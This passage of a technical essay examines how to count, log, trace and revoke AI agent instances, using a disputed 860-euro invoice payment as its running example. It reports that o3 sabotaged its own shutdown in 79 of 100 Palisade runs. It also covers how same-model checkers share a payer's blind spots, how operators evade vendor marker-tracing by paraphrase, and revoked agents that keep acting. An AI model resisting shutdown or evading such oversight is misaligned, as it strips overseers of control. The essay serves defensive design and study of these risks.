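The most direct fix is to count the accountable party. In Alice's delegated tokens, the user field identifies that party, so all of her instances share one request limit, just as they share one spending cap. For an agent that acts on its own behalf, the service can count the organisation that registered it. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents have no legal standing of their own and that delegated authority traces back to a person or organisation that has such standing. This also matches Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of a principal as the unit of accountability.

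The same rule works for approvals. Everything that acts for Alice counts as Alice, however many instances she runs. GitHub, which hosts software projects, applies a version of this to its coding agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a project requires approvals, approval from the user who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve it.

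A shared limit lets one runaway instance use up the allowance of all the others. The company can add a lower limit for each instance, as long as it keeps the total limit for the person. A fraudster can also register five companies with an outside service, and the limit is then only as effective as the service's checks on its customers. Tying each identity to a security chip would make identities cost money, but a rich operator can buy more chips. Douceur described the same problem with computing power.

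A public website has no list of employees to count, but it could ask for a *proof of personhood*, a credential showing that its holder is a human who hasn't already received one. An issuer checks each applicant, for example in person, against a government document or with an iris scan. In privacy-preserving designs, the credential produces a different pseudonym for each website. This lets a site recognise a second registration by the same person but prevents sites from tracking her by comparing their records.

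Issuing one credential per person suits limits well, because someone who runs 40 agents with one credential still gets one allowance. It is weaker against people who sell or lend their credentials, and it excludes anyone whom the issuer can't or won't check. The issuer also becomes the central authority that Douceur described. If it issues a credential by mistake, every service that accepts the credential may count a person who doesn't exist. For approving payments, the company's own staff list is better because it identifies the approver, which a pseudonym doesn't.

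Neither method shows that a person made the decision. Bob can hand his credential to an agent, and the company would then have two people accountable for a decision made by two instances of one model.

### A checker with the payer's blind spots

Suppose Alice's payer submits each payment and Bob's checker has to approve it. Both run on the same weights. The numbers below are illustrative:

| | Checker errs independently | Checker shares the payer's errors |
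|---|---|---|
| Invoices the payer gets wrong | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong invoices the checker misses | 10% | 60% |
| Wrong payments that get through | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Wrong payments per 10,000 invoices | 40 | 240 |

The correlated checker still stops 160 of the 400 errors. But an administrator who assumed it was independent, and multiplied 4 percent by 10 percent, would expect only a sixth of the actual losses. The log would record two approvals whether the checker was correlated or independent.

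Adding more copies hardly helps. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models repeated checks by giving each wrong output its own probability *α* of acceptance. A wrong output passes *k* checks with probability *α*ᵏ, so the share of errors that survive is the average of *α*ᵏ over all errors. In the example, suppose that five-ninths of the payer's errors are in a blind spot where every copy accepts them (*α* = 1), and that each copy has a one-in-ten chance of accepting any other error (*α* = 0.1). One check then misses 60 percent of errors, as in the table. A second check reduces wrong payments from 2.4 to 2.24 percent of invoices, and further copies cannot bring them below 2.2 percent. With independent checkers, the second check would have reduced them from 0.4 to 0.04 percent.

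### How often models share errors

Whether 60 percent is realistic depends on how strongly models' errors coincide, which several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured.

The closest test within one model is *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. They accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had produced them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because it made the same or a compatible error in 79.0 percent of cases.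 The models were poor checkers in general, wrong in about half of their verdicts, so the 71 percent figure can't be used to predict results for invoices. Their bias toward accepting their own errors is more worrying because it appeared in all six models.

A new instance can catch some mistakes that the payer would miss. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct mistakes in their own output even though they correct the same mistakes in someone else's, with an average blind spot rate of 64.5 percent. A new instance receives the payer's work as someone else's, so it can avoid this blind spot, but it can't supply knowledge that the weights lack.

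Different models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions.

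These agreement rates apply only when both models are already wrong. In the invoice example, the company needs to know how often the checker errs on the invoices that the payer gets wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this more directly by having nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items from each of three language-reasoning datasets. The correlation φ between two models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items, averaged between 0.33 and 0.39, depending on the dataset. A group of *k* judges with an average correlation φ is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. On one dataset, all nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case.

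The invoice example falls within this range. If the checker errs on a tenth of all invoices, counting good ones that it rejects, the correlation is

φ = (0.024 − 0.04 × 0.10) / √(0.04 × 0.96 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.34.

At Kohli's lowest and highest average correlations, the checker would miss about 58 and 67 percent of the payer's errors. The comparison is rough because Kohli's models erred on 28 to 36 percent of the items in one dataset, many of which people also dispute, and errors on routine invoices may coincide less. Still, Kohli's correlations are between *different* models, so buying the checker from another company may not be enough to bring losses near 0.4 percent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found slightly more independence in a panel of ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.51 independent ones, but changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate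 shared errors.

The choice of model does matter, however. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how alike 38 models are by compressing pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts, since texts that share more patterns compress into a smaller file. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 on a measure of shared wrong answers and the least similar averaged 0.086, where 0 is chance. In this sample, picking a dissimilar model therefore roughly halved the shared errors above chance but didn't eliminate them.

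Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether it helps to buy a second model for review, using 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh instances of Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one by a fresh instance and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Adding a cheap model from another company was no better than adding a second instance of Claude Opus 4.6. The use of planted errors is also a limitation, because *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* argues that a checker's blind spots show up only on errors the first model actually makes. To measure its own checker, a company should collect invoices that its payer got wrong and count how many the checker accepts.

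### Choosing the second approver

The evidence suggests dividing approvals according to what could go wrong:

| Decision at the invoice company | Second approver |
|---|---|
| Did the reader leave out a line of the invoice? | Another instance of the same model |
| Does a vaguely worded delivery note match the order? | A different model |
| Is this the supplier's recorded account, and is the invoice still unpaid? | A fixed rule |
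| Should the company accept a supplier's new bank details? | A person |

**A second instance** costs little to run and can catch mistakes caused by the first one's context, such as losing track of a page in a long session. It works best with different material and specific instructions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that models checking a chain of reasoning caught 31 percent of omissions with a general prompt and 79 percent with a list of error types, at the same rate of false alarms. A second instance shouldn't be the only safeguard against a forged invoice, because text that deceives one copy will probably deceive another. If the checker sees only the order and the delivery note, the forger has to find another way to deceive it.

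**A different model** is worth its cost when the decision requires judgment and a mistake would be expensive but recoverable. It may resist an attack that works on the payer, since models differed widely in the injection tests that Mellafe Zuvic summarised. It should be about as capable as the payer but ideally different in other ways. The company also has to let a second supplier read its invoices.

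**A fixed rule** is the best approver for anything the company can state exactly. It shares no weights with the payer, and persuasive wording in an invoice has no effect on it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that checkers from the same lineage as the model they check leave more undetected errors, whereas a perfect deterministic check leaves none. Real rules are imperfect because they depend on the records they check and miss whatever their author didn't foresee. Clark and Wilson's four steps translate well into such rules. For example, the payment system can refuse to pay unless it finds a matching order, delivery record and invoice. This works only if the payer can't create any of them.

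A person should approve payments that are large or hard to reverse, exceptions to the fixed rules, and changes to the records that the rules rely on. People also make the same errors as one another, but less often than models do. By Kohli's measure, human judgments were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while those of the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. A person can also answer for the decision afterwards. If she had to approve everything, approval fatigue would undo these advantages, so AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends pausing for approval only before high-risk actions.

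Since September 2026, administrators can let Copilot's approval of a proposed code change count toward the number of approvals a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new changes cancel the approval. Restricting it by file is a sensible way to let a model approve documentation while people approve payment code. But if Copilot also wrote the change, the project may be relying on the same model to both write and review it.

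If a rule requires a person's approval, the payment system also has to detect when an agent answers in that person's place. If Bob's checker approves with a delegated token, the actor field identifies the instance, so the system can refuse to count the approval as Bob's. If the checker uses Bob's logged-in browser, the approval looks like his own. For its largest payments, the company should therefore require a step the agent can't complete from the browser, such as touching a physical security key, and show Bob the payee and amount on a device the agent doesn't control. The touch proves only that somebody was there with the key, so Bob could still approve an invoice he hasn't read.

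## Tracing an action to an instance and a person

On Friday, 4 December, at 9:07, the payment system sent 860 euros to Lindner Print on Alice's authority. On Monday Alice notices the payment and doesn't remember asking for it. The payment passed every check. The instance that made it ended on Friday, so the company has to trace the payment from its records.

### What a log entry must contain

AIMS requires logs that last and that reveal tampering. A common method is to store in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the sequence after it. Kasselman and colleagues also list the minimum that the log must record. For Alice's payment it might look like this:

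| Required by AIMS | Entry for the disputed payment |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `inv-020` |
| User or system that delegated authority, if any | Alice |
| Resource or tool | The payment system |
| Action requested, and the decision | Pay Lindner Print 860 euros; allowed |
| Time, and an identifier for the request or transaction | 09:07:14; request 7f3a |
| Security or risk status that influenced the decision | Attestation valid, risk normal |
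| Any revocation or other remedy, and its cause | None |

The request identifier lets an investigator match this entry with the agent platform's log. Without it, she would have to compare timestamps from clocks that may not be synchronized. The log should hold a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token itself, so that a thief who reads the log can't use the token.

The first field is the most important and the least strictly defined. Because AIMS lets a company treat a whole product as one agent, a log that lists only "the payer" can meet the minimum without showing which of the company's payers acted. A specific name such as `inv-020` also becomes useless once the platform deletes its record of which session had that name, so the company should keep that record as long as it keeps the log.

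### Forty candidates, four or one

How far the investigation gets depends on which of these entries the payment system wrote:

```
09:07:14  client=invoice-platform                          pay "Lindner Print" 860.00 EUR
09:07:14  client=invoice-platform  user=alice              pay "Lindner Print" 860.00 EUR
09:07:14  client=invoice-platform  user=alice  actor=inv-020  pay "Lindner Print" 860.00 EUR
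```

The first entry doesn't show which of the 40 instances running at 9:07 took the action, or that Alice was involved. If reading a session's transcript takes 15 minutes, checking all 40 would take ten hours.

The second entry leaves four possible instances: Alice's main instance (`inv-017`) and its reader, checker and payer. The authorization server's records may narrow these to `inv-017` and the payer, because the reader and checker never had the right to pay.

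The third entry leaves only one possible instance, so the investigator can open the right transcript immediately. However, the entry identifies only the credential, so another process using a shared or copied key would produce the same entry.

### What Microsoft's logs record

Products don't always even distinguish agents from other actors. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation for Entra Agent ID stated that audit logs don't distinguish agent identities from other types by default. The logs attribute an agent's actions under its own identity to a *service principal*, Entra's term for an application's identity. Some agents also have user accounts, as employees do, and the logs attribute actions taken through those accounts to users. An auditor who filters the log for human activity will therefore also get some agent activity.

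The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft's services, had the same gap. They recorded requests from agents as requests from applications or users. An auditor can still tell which requests came from agents by looking up the identifier in each entry in the directory or matching it with the sign-in logs, but she has to know to do this and repeat it for every entry that matters.

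The documentation said the Graph logs did not "currently" separate agents, so Microsoft may have changed them since. A company that relies on these logs can check by having a test agent make a harmless change and seeing whether the log entry identifies it as an agent. Even a log that labelled agents correctly would identify only an Entra agent identity, which can run many sessions.

### Identifiers for single conversations

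*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier. It defines an instance roughly as one user's chat session, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently if the users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. Existing labels were too coarse to distinguish these sessions, since an API key identifies a user or device at one service, and a system's published documentation covers all of its sessions.

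Their ID combines an identifier for the instance with a set of *attributes*, which are facts that might matter to anyone dealing with that instance. They tentatively suggest three attributes: the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and links to the instances that created this one or that this one created.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the links with a scam. A user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent starts subagents at several AI companies. Each subagent gives its ID to the phone company, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the subagents to the first agent and, with a warrant if necessary, to its user. They concede that the police could often do this already by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose AI companies that don't issue IDs, unless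 the phone company refuses to connect agents without one.

An ID is useful as evidence only if nobody altered it in transit, its stated issuer really issued it, it belongs to the instance that presented it, and the recipient trusts the issuer. Standards writers have since worked mainly on the first three conditions. In McGuinness's instance profile, a signature shows who issued the ID, and a key ties it to the instance. Tokens that list earlier actors provide some of the links between parent agents and subagents.

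Work on incident histories has progressed less, partly because of privacy. McGuinness recommends short-lived instances to protect privacy, but these have almost no history to attach. Chan and colleagues had already recognized the danger of tracking, comparing IDs to the cookies websites use to follow visitors. They tentatively suggest that a reloaded session keep its old ID so that its history stays with it, although a new ID linked to the old one would also work.

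Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that identity schemes for agents were at an early stage, and that nobody could yet tell whether they would work at scale. That judgment still holds for the part of the field that matters most to Alice's company, because the instance profile is still a personal draft.

Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. If an attacker's agent can pass as someone else's, an innocent user may be accused and lack the expertise to defend herself. The company should therefore compare the entry for `inv-020` with the platform's transcript before it blames anyone.

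### Searching a model vendor's logs for a planted marker

An agent that only needs a victim's attention may not present a credential to any service. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes tracing such an agent through the vendor, the company that hosts its model. The vendor logs every call to the model under a customer's account but doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere, and the victim sees the harm but doesn't know which account is behind it. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was attacked in 2026, it investigated the intrusion while OpenAI separately investigated an anomaly in one of its own evaluations. According to the paper, the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

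Their method connects the two sides on purpose:

1. The victim reports the agent to an *authority*, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority puts a secret marker into something the agent will read, for example a chat reply, a web page or a file.
3. It notes when the agent reads the marker.
4. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
5. Each vendor searches what its customers' sessions received in that window. It returns a ranked list of matches or deals with the account itself.

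The agent's operator doesn't have to cooperate or register anything in advance. If the operator isn't trying to hide, the marker can be an unusual string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19. In the tests, the search found every planted code in conversations and hacking exercises. On web pages, the main difficulty was that ordinary processing, such as summarising, sometimes removed the code before it reached the model.

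A malicious operator can have another program paraphrase everything first, which destroys any code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use properties that survive paraphrase, such as a caller's anger or the purpose of a web page. Each is common, so the authority secretly draws several from a list of about 30, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. With five properties, the results were:

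| Setting | Properties required | Found, no evasion | Found after paraphrase | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked inputs matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the whole list of properties but not which ones the authority drew, so it rewrites every one it finds. This defeats the method in most short conversations. In a separate run of the hacking exercises with six properties, it also reduced the share the agent solved from 39 to 17 percent. An operator could instead discard every input that might be marked, but in the strictest tests this meant throwing away 84.0 percent of ordinary conversations.

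Even an error rate of 1.5 percent would produce 150 false matches alongside the true one if 10,000 conversations were active in the time window. Requiring six of the nine properties to match cuts this to about 20, but the search then finds only 79.0 percent of marked conversations. The authority could also repeat the test with fresh markers and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the errors were independent, two rounds at 1.5 percent would leave about two false matches, but a session that resembles the markers once may well do so again.

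The error rates are uncertain. A language model wrote the test conversations, and the false-match rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions. For web pages and hacking exercises, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the markers easier to find. Chocron and colleagues want someone to review each match before anyone acts on it.

The method cannot trace agents that run on the operator's own hardware, because no vendor keeps a log and there is no account to find. It still applies to an open model if the operator rents it from a hosting service. A determined criminal can therefore avoid being traced by self-hosting, but would have to give up the strongest commercial models.

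The method could help Alice's company even though `inv-020` has ended. Chocron and colleagues count any passage as a marker if it is long enough and unique within the time window, and the payment system's confirmation number probably qualifies. If the vendor still has Friday's logs, it could find the session that received that number. But the account belongs to the company, so the vendor could trace the session only to the company, which would need its own records to connect the session to Alice.

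The drawback for everyone else is that vendors keep what their customers' agents read and search it on request. Chocron and colleagues limit the intrusion by having the vendor run the search itself and accept only authenticated, recorded requests. But a government that marked its own website could still identify a journalist's research agent as easily as a scammer's. Protection against such misuse depends on who may make requests and whether vendors refuse improper ones.

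### Thin and thick identity

The methods so far are all meant to find a person or company behind the agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this *thin* identity and argues that the law will also need *thick* identity. Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human who may be held responsible for it. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a court could hold a unit itself liable.

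Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is insufficient because an owner may take every reasonable precaution and still be unable to foresee what the agent will do, in which case fining the owner prevents nothing. When an employee commits a crime on her own initiative, the law can punish her as well as her employer, and they want a similar option for agents.

A penalty works only if it falls on the right party. In one thought experiment, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Similarly, whether Alice's four instances are one agent or four depends on whether they pursue the same goals, which no one can tell from their names or weights.

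There is little evidence about how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, but it may only show that the models are sensitive to wording.

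An instance identifier doesn't provide thick identity. `inv-020` existed for a few minutes and owned nothing, so a court couldn't fine it or expect it to behave better in the future.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, that AIs would run and people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI with the A-corp's master key could issue limited tokens to other instances, for example one that permits purchases of up to 100 dollars. Anything an instance did with a valid token would legally be the A-corp's act. A public registry would list the owners and the public keys, so that a bank could check a token and an investigator could trace it to the owners.

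Thick identity is supposed to emerge from competition, without anyone having to decide in theory how many agents there are. Agents need money and computing power, and an A-corp's assets would provide both. An AI that gave broad authority to another with different goals would risk losing those assets, so it would have reason to choose its partners carefully. A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt, and the survivors would be those whose parts worked toward the same goals.

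Whether AIs would respond to penalties at all is disputed. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent can respond without feeling fear, as long as it pursues goals and the penalty makes them harder to reach. This argument is reasonable for an agent that manages a budget over months, but weak for a payment agent that runs for ten minutes and never learns of the penalty.

By default, an A-corp's owners would lose only what they had invested. If someone puts 1,000 euros into an A-corp and it causes 100,000 euros of damage, the victim may recover only 1 percent. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already hold the owners of fraudulent or underfunded companies liable, and that lawmakers could remove the limit on liability. Compulsory insurance would protect victims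 more directly, since they shouldn't have to win a second lawsuit against the owners.

The lessons of competition also come through failures, some of which harm outsiders. Competition can't deter an agent whose first serious offence is catastrophic, or one that expects to be beyond the reach of the courts afterwards. And if a thief uses a stolen key, the rule that a valid token settles who acted would make the A-corp liable for something that none of its AIs did.

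The thin half of the proposal is useful without the thick half. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whom Arbel and colleagues cite as opponents, would leave responsibility with people and the companies that deploy agents. Alice's employer already has assets, owners and an entry in a company register, so Lindner Print and the bank know whom to sue. A register of owners would help more with agents that nobody has claimed. The claim that markets would sort AIs into coherent agents is still a conjecture, and a court can settle the dispute over 860 euros without relying on it.

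### Anonymous agents that the state can trace

A public register of owners exposes everyone who uses an agent, including people who have done nothing wrong. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that hides owners from businesses but lets the authorities find them. The system divides the information between two government bodies.

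When a person registers, the Ministry of Public Security checks her identity and gives the State Information Center a reference number but not her name. The Center links the number to her agent's public key. The agent can then prove to a service that it belongs to a verified person without revealing who she is. Neither body can trace an agent to a person alone, so a legal authority must first compel the Center to hand over the reference number and then compel the Ministry to match it to a name.

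| | A-corp registry | Chinese system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can learn the owner's name | Anyone who consults the ownership records | A legal authority that compels both bodies |
| What a business can check | The A-corp and the limits of the token | That a verified person stands behind the agent |
| Where the trace ends | The A-corp and its owners | The owner, and the group of agents that share a key |

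The last row matters for subagents. In the Chinese system, a subagent that uses its parent's connection also uses its parent's key, so nobody can tell their signatures apart. If Alice ran `inv-017` and its three subagents this way, a trace would identify Alice but not which of the four agents acted, as with the second log entry. The paper by He and colleagues lists this as a limitation.

The main weakness, which He and colleagues acknowledge, is that the separation between the two bodies is legal and organisational. No cryptography prevents a government that controls both from combining their records. The State Information Center can also recognise all of one person's agents as belonging to the same unnamed owner. A design that required a key from each of several parties would resist abuse better, as He and colleagues also acknowledge, but it would be harder to operate, and the state would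 probably appoint the parties anyway.

They advise asking whom the user has more reason to fear. Hiding her name is a real benefit if the threat is companies that profit from her data, but if it is the state, she is better off holding her own credentials and deciding what to disclose. They add that no state should run such a system unless its courts can restrain the tracing authority, but they don't judge whether China meets that condition. Several of them work for the organisations that run the system, so the paper is best read as a careful account by the system's builders. It predates the public launch, which they scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, and contains no performance measurements.

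### When the right instance isn't the cause

Suppose the company has the best of the three log entries. The transcript of `inv-020` shows that it paid because `inv-017` told it to. The transcript of `inv-017` shows that Alice had typed "settle whatever is overdue" on Friday morning. The invoice from Lindner Print had the wrong due date. The platform's standing instructions were to pay overdue invoices promptly, and the model didn't compare the date with the order.

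The log identifies the instance and the person, and still doesn't settle where the fault lay. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to its training, its operator's instructions, its user's request and its surroundings, which often conflict. The company can investigate by restoring `inv-017` to the moment before its decision, changing one thing and running it again:

| Possible fault | What to change in the rerun |
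|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Replace Alice's request with a precise one |
| The input | Correct the date on the invoice |
| The configuration | Add an instruction to check dates against the order |
| The weights | Use another model with the same context |

One rerun proves little, because a model's choices are partly random. Suppose `inv-017` orders the payment in 46 of 50 reruns with the original invoice, but in only 3 of 50 when the date is corrected. The wrong date clearly made a difference. But if the extra instruction to check dates also reduces the number to 3, the configuration made just as much difference. Reruns can show which changes would have prevented the payment, but not whether the supplier, the platform's developers, the model's maker or Alice ought to have made them. That depends on contracts, the law and what each could reasonably have expected. He et al. make the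 related point that tracing can lead to a definite legal person who isn't the one responsible.

The rerun also needs the model's version, the standing instructions and the text the agent read, none of which are in the AIMS minimum. AIMS does recommend that operators be able to reconstruct a task's whole chain of delegated authority, calls and results. If an agent spends money, the company should also save the full context of each payment decision. These records contain confidential prices and everything Alice typed, so the company should restrict who can read them, and should delete them when the period for disputing a payment ends.

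The answer also determines how many other instances the company has to worry about. A wrong date on the invoice affects only the instances that read it, and a vague request affects only the instances that worked on it. A fault in the standing instructions affects every instance that received them, and a fault in the weights affects all 40.

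## Cutting off and retiring instances

`inv-020` ended by itself soon after it paid Lindner Print, so nobody had to stop it. If Alice had noticed the payment at 9:08, the agent would still have been running, and the company would have had to stop it from paying anyone else. The platform can kill a process in about a second, but the agent's credentials keep working afterwards, and a copy or a thief may hold them too. The company therefore also has to end the agent's access.

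### Six places to cut

Suppose ten of the 40 instances are payers and only `inv-020` has gone wrong. The company can cut off access at six levels:

| What the company cuts off | How quickly it works | Innocent instances that stop |
|---|---|---|
| One token | At once if the service checks every token with the authorization server, otherwise when the token expires | None, but `inv-020` can ask for another token |
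| The instance | At once at services that can block its name, otherwise when its last token expires | None |
| Its parent and all descendants | As slowly as the slowest service that any of them uses | Three: `inv-017`, the reader and the checker |
| The agent type | New tokens stop at once, while old ones run out | Nine other payers |
| The whole platform | At once at services that refuse its client ID | 39 |
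| The model version | As long as it takes to find every agent that runs on it | 39, and any other agents in the company on the same model |

Cutting off a wider group of instances is often faster, because most services can refuse a platform's client ID with a single rule, while few can refuse one instance. An administrator in a hurry will therefore probably stop all 40. This is sensible for payments, since a supplier rarely notices a ten-minute delay and the company can let the other 39 resume once it identifies from the log which instance made the payment. It would be a worse choice for agents that answer customers' calls.

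An Entra administrator can stop all agents of one type by disabling their blueprint, which Microsoft says prevents them from authenticating. Some agents may already hold tokens, however, so the administrator should test whether those tokens still work afterwards.

### Letting credentials lapse

A company can cut off an instance by refusing to renew its credentials. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. The company doesn't have to contact the services that accept the credentials, which is convenient when an agent has used a dozen services.

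In Carleton's draft, a platform can retire an agent only by ceasing to sign assertions for it. The authorization server receives no notice that the agent is permanently gone. Carleton calls this a gap and lists possible remedies, including a pushed message and an *epoch*, a marker that could invalidate everything issued before a given time for one issuer or group of agents.

Until the credentials lapse, the retired agent still has access. The assertion in Carleton's example lasts five minutes, and suppose the access token does too:

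1. At 9:00:00 the platform signs an assertion for the agent, and retires the agent immediately afterwards.
2. At 9:04:59 the agent exchanges the assertion for an access token.
3. At 9:09:59 the token expires.

The agent has kept its access for almost ten minutes, enough for about 300 calls at one every two seconds. An ordinary instance uses its assertion immediately and loses access after about five minutes, but a thief has a reason to delay using the assertion, because waiting extends the access.

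The agent can extend its access by exchanging tokens again. At 9:09:58 it could exchange its token for another that lasts until 9:14:58. If *A* is the lifetime of the assertion, *T* that of each token and *k* the number of further exchanges, access can last for up to *A* + (*k* + 1)*T*. If both lifetimes are five minutes, ten further exchanges extend access to an hour, or 1,800 calls. The authorization server can prevent this by never letting a new token expire later than the token exchanged for it. The limit then stays at ten minutes however many exchanges the agent makes.

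Shorter lifetimes also help. If the assertion and the token each last one minute, the agent can run for two minutes and make 60 calls. But 40 instances would then need 40 new tokens a minute instead of eight, and a two-minute outage of the authorization server would stop them all. Carleton recommends making assertions as short-lived as availability allows.

The number of minutes a revoked credential keeps working is a poor measure of the risk, because agents work at such different speeds. *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, a 2026 paper, opens with an agent that makes 47 unauthorised API calls after an authority has revoked its credential. It compares revocation to a problem in computer hardware, where several processors keep their own copies of a value and, when one changes it, the others go on using the old value. Services likewise go on accepting a cancelled token until the revocation reaches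 them. The paper's design includes limits on the number of operations as well as on time. A token that works for only 20 calls limits the company's exposure to 20 calls, whether the agent makes them in a second or an hour. This requires a count of all the calls made with the token, though, and a service that checks tokens on its own can count only the calls it receives.

The damage also depends on what each call can do. A reader could copy 300 price agreements in ten minutes. The payer could try to pay Keller Paper 300 times and still spend no more than the 1,200 euros allowed for its task, provided the payment system tracks the total.

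A token's expiry also may not match the end of the work. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after the agent has finished its task, or expire halfway through. If it expires early, the agent needs new authorization, and whoever grants it may no longer know what the work was for. Surapani and colleagues add that a call may be proper as the first step of a task but improper as the fiftieth. The platform should therefore cancel a task's tokens when the task ends instead of waiting for them to expire.

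### Sending a revocation signal

To stop an instance sooner, the company has to notify the services that accept its tokens. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) is a standard way to send such notices between organisations, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what they can contain. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025. For `inv-020` the process might go like this:

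1. The payment system subscribes to security notices from the company's authorization server.
2. An administrator ends the session of `inv-020`.
3. The authorization server sends a signed `session-revoked` notice that identifies the session.
4. The payment system checks the signature, ends any matching session and discards the tokens it has stored for it.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) lets the sender of a revocation notice combine a session, a user, a device and a *tenant* (one customer's part of a shared service), and the revocation applies to every session that matches the combination. A notice that names only Alice would end her own sessions along with those of her agents. The profile also has notices for changed credentials, a higher risk level and similar events, so a service can reduce an agent's access without ending it.

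CAEP has no notice that covers an instance and everything it started, so the sender has to list the descendants or identify something they share, such as the user. Products may support even less. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July draft of the minimum products need to work together, requires only two ways to name the subject of a revocation: an email address, or an issuer with an identifier. The company could use the second for `inv-020` by naming its attester as the issuer. But a product can conform to the profile and still look for that name only among its users, not in the field that identifies the actor, so an administrator should test this before relying on it.

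Delivery takes time too. A sender can push notices to the payment system, or the payment system can collect them at intervals, which is the default. If it collects them once a minute, `inv-020` may make another 30 calls before it receives the notice. AIMS (Kasselman and colleagues) makes subscribing to notices optional, but requires a service that receives one to enforce it "without undue delay" and stop using the affected tokens and stored decisions. It sets no time limit.

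A company that sends revocation signals still needs short credential lifetimes, because an agent keeps its access if the signal is lost. Access ends within seconds if the signal arrives and within ten minutes if it doesn't.

### Descendants and their other parents

Cancelling the token of `inv-017` may or may not stop the tokens that its subagents obtained in exchange for it. This depends on the implementation, the type of token or the deployment (*ResidualAuth*, 2026).

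If every child token contains a reference to its parent's token, cancelling one token can also disable every token below it. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that the service follow these references upward and check whether any ancestor has been cancelled. Each level adds to the delay. A token at the fifth level, for example, has four ancestors to check.

Another remedy is a heartbeat, in which a subagent keeps its credentials only while it receives regular proof that its parent is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (October 2026) discusses an existing scheme of this kind and explains that it limits the *zombie window*, the time for which a subagent can outlive its parent's authority. However, if a parent crashes, its subagents' work stops too.

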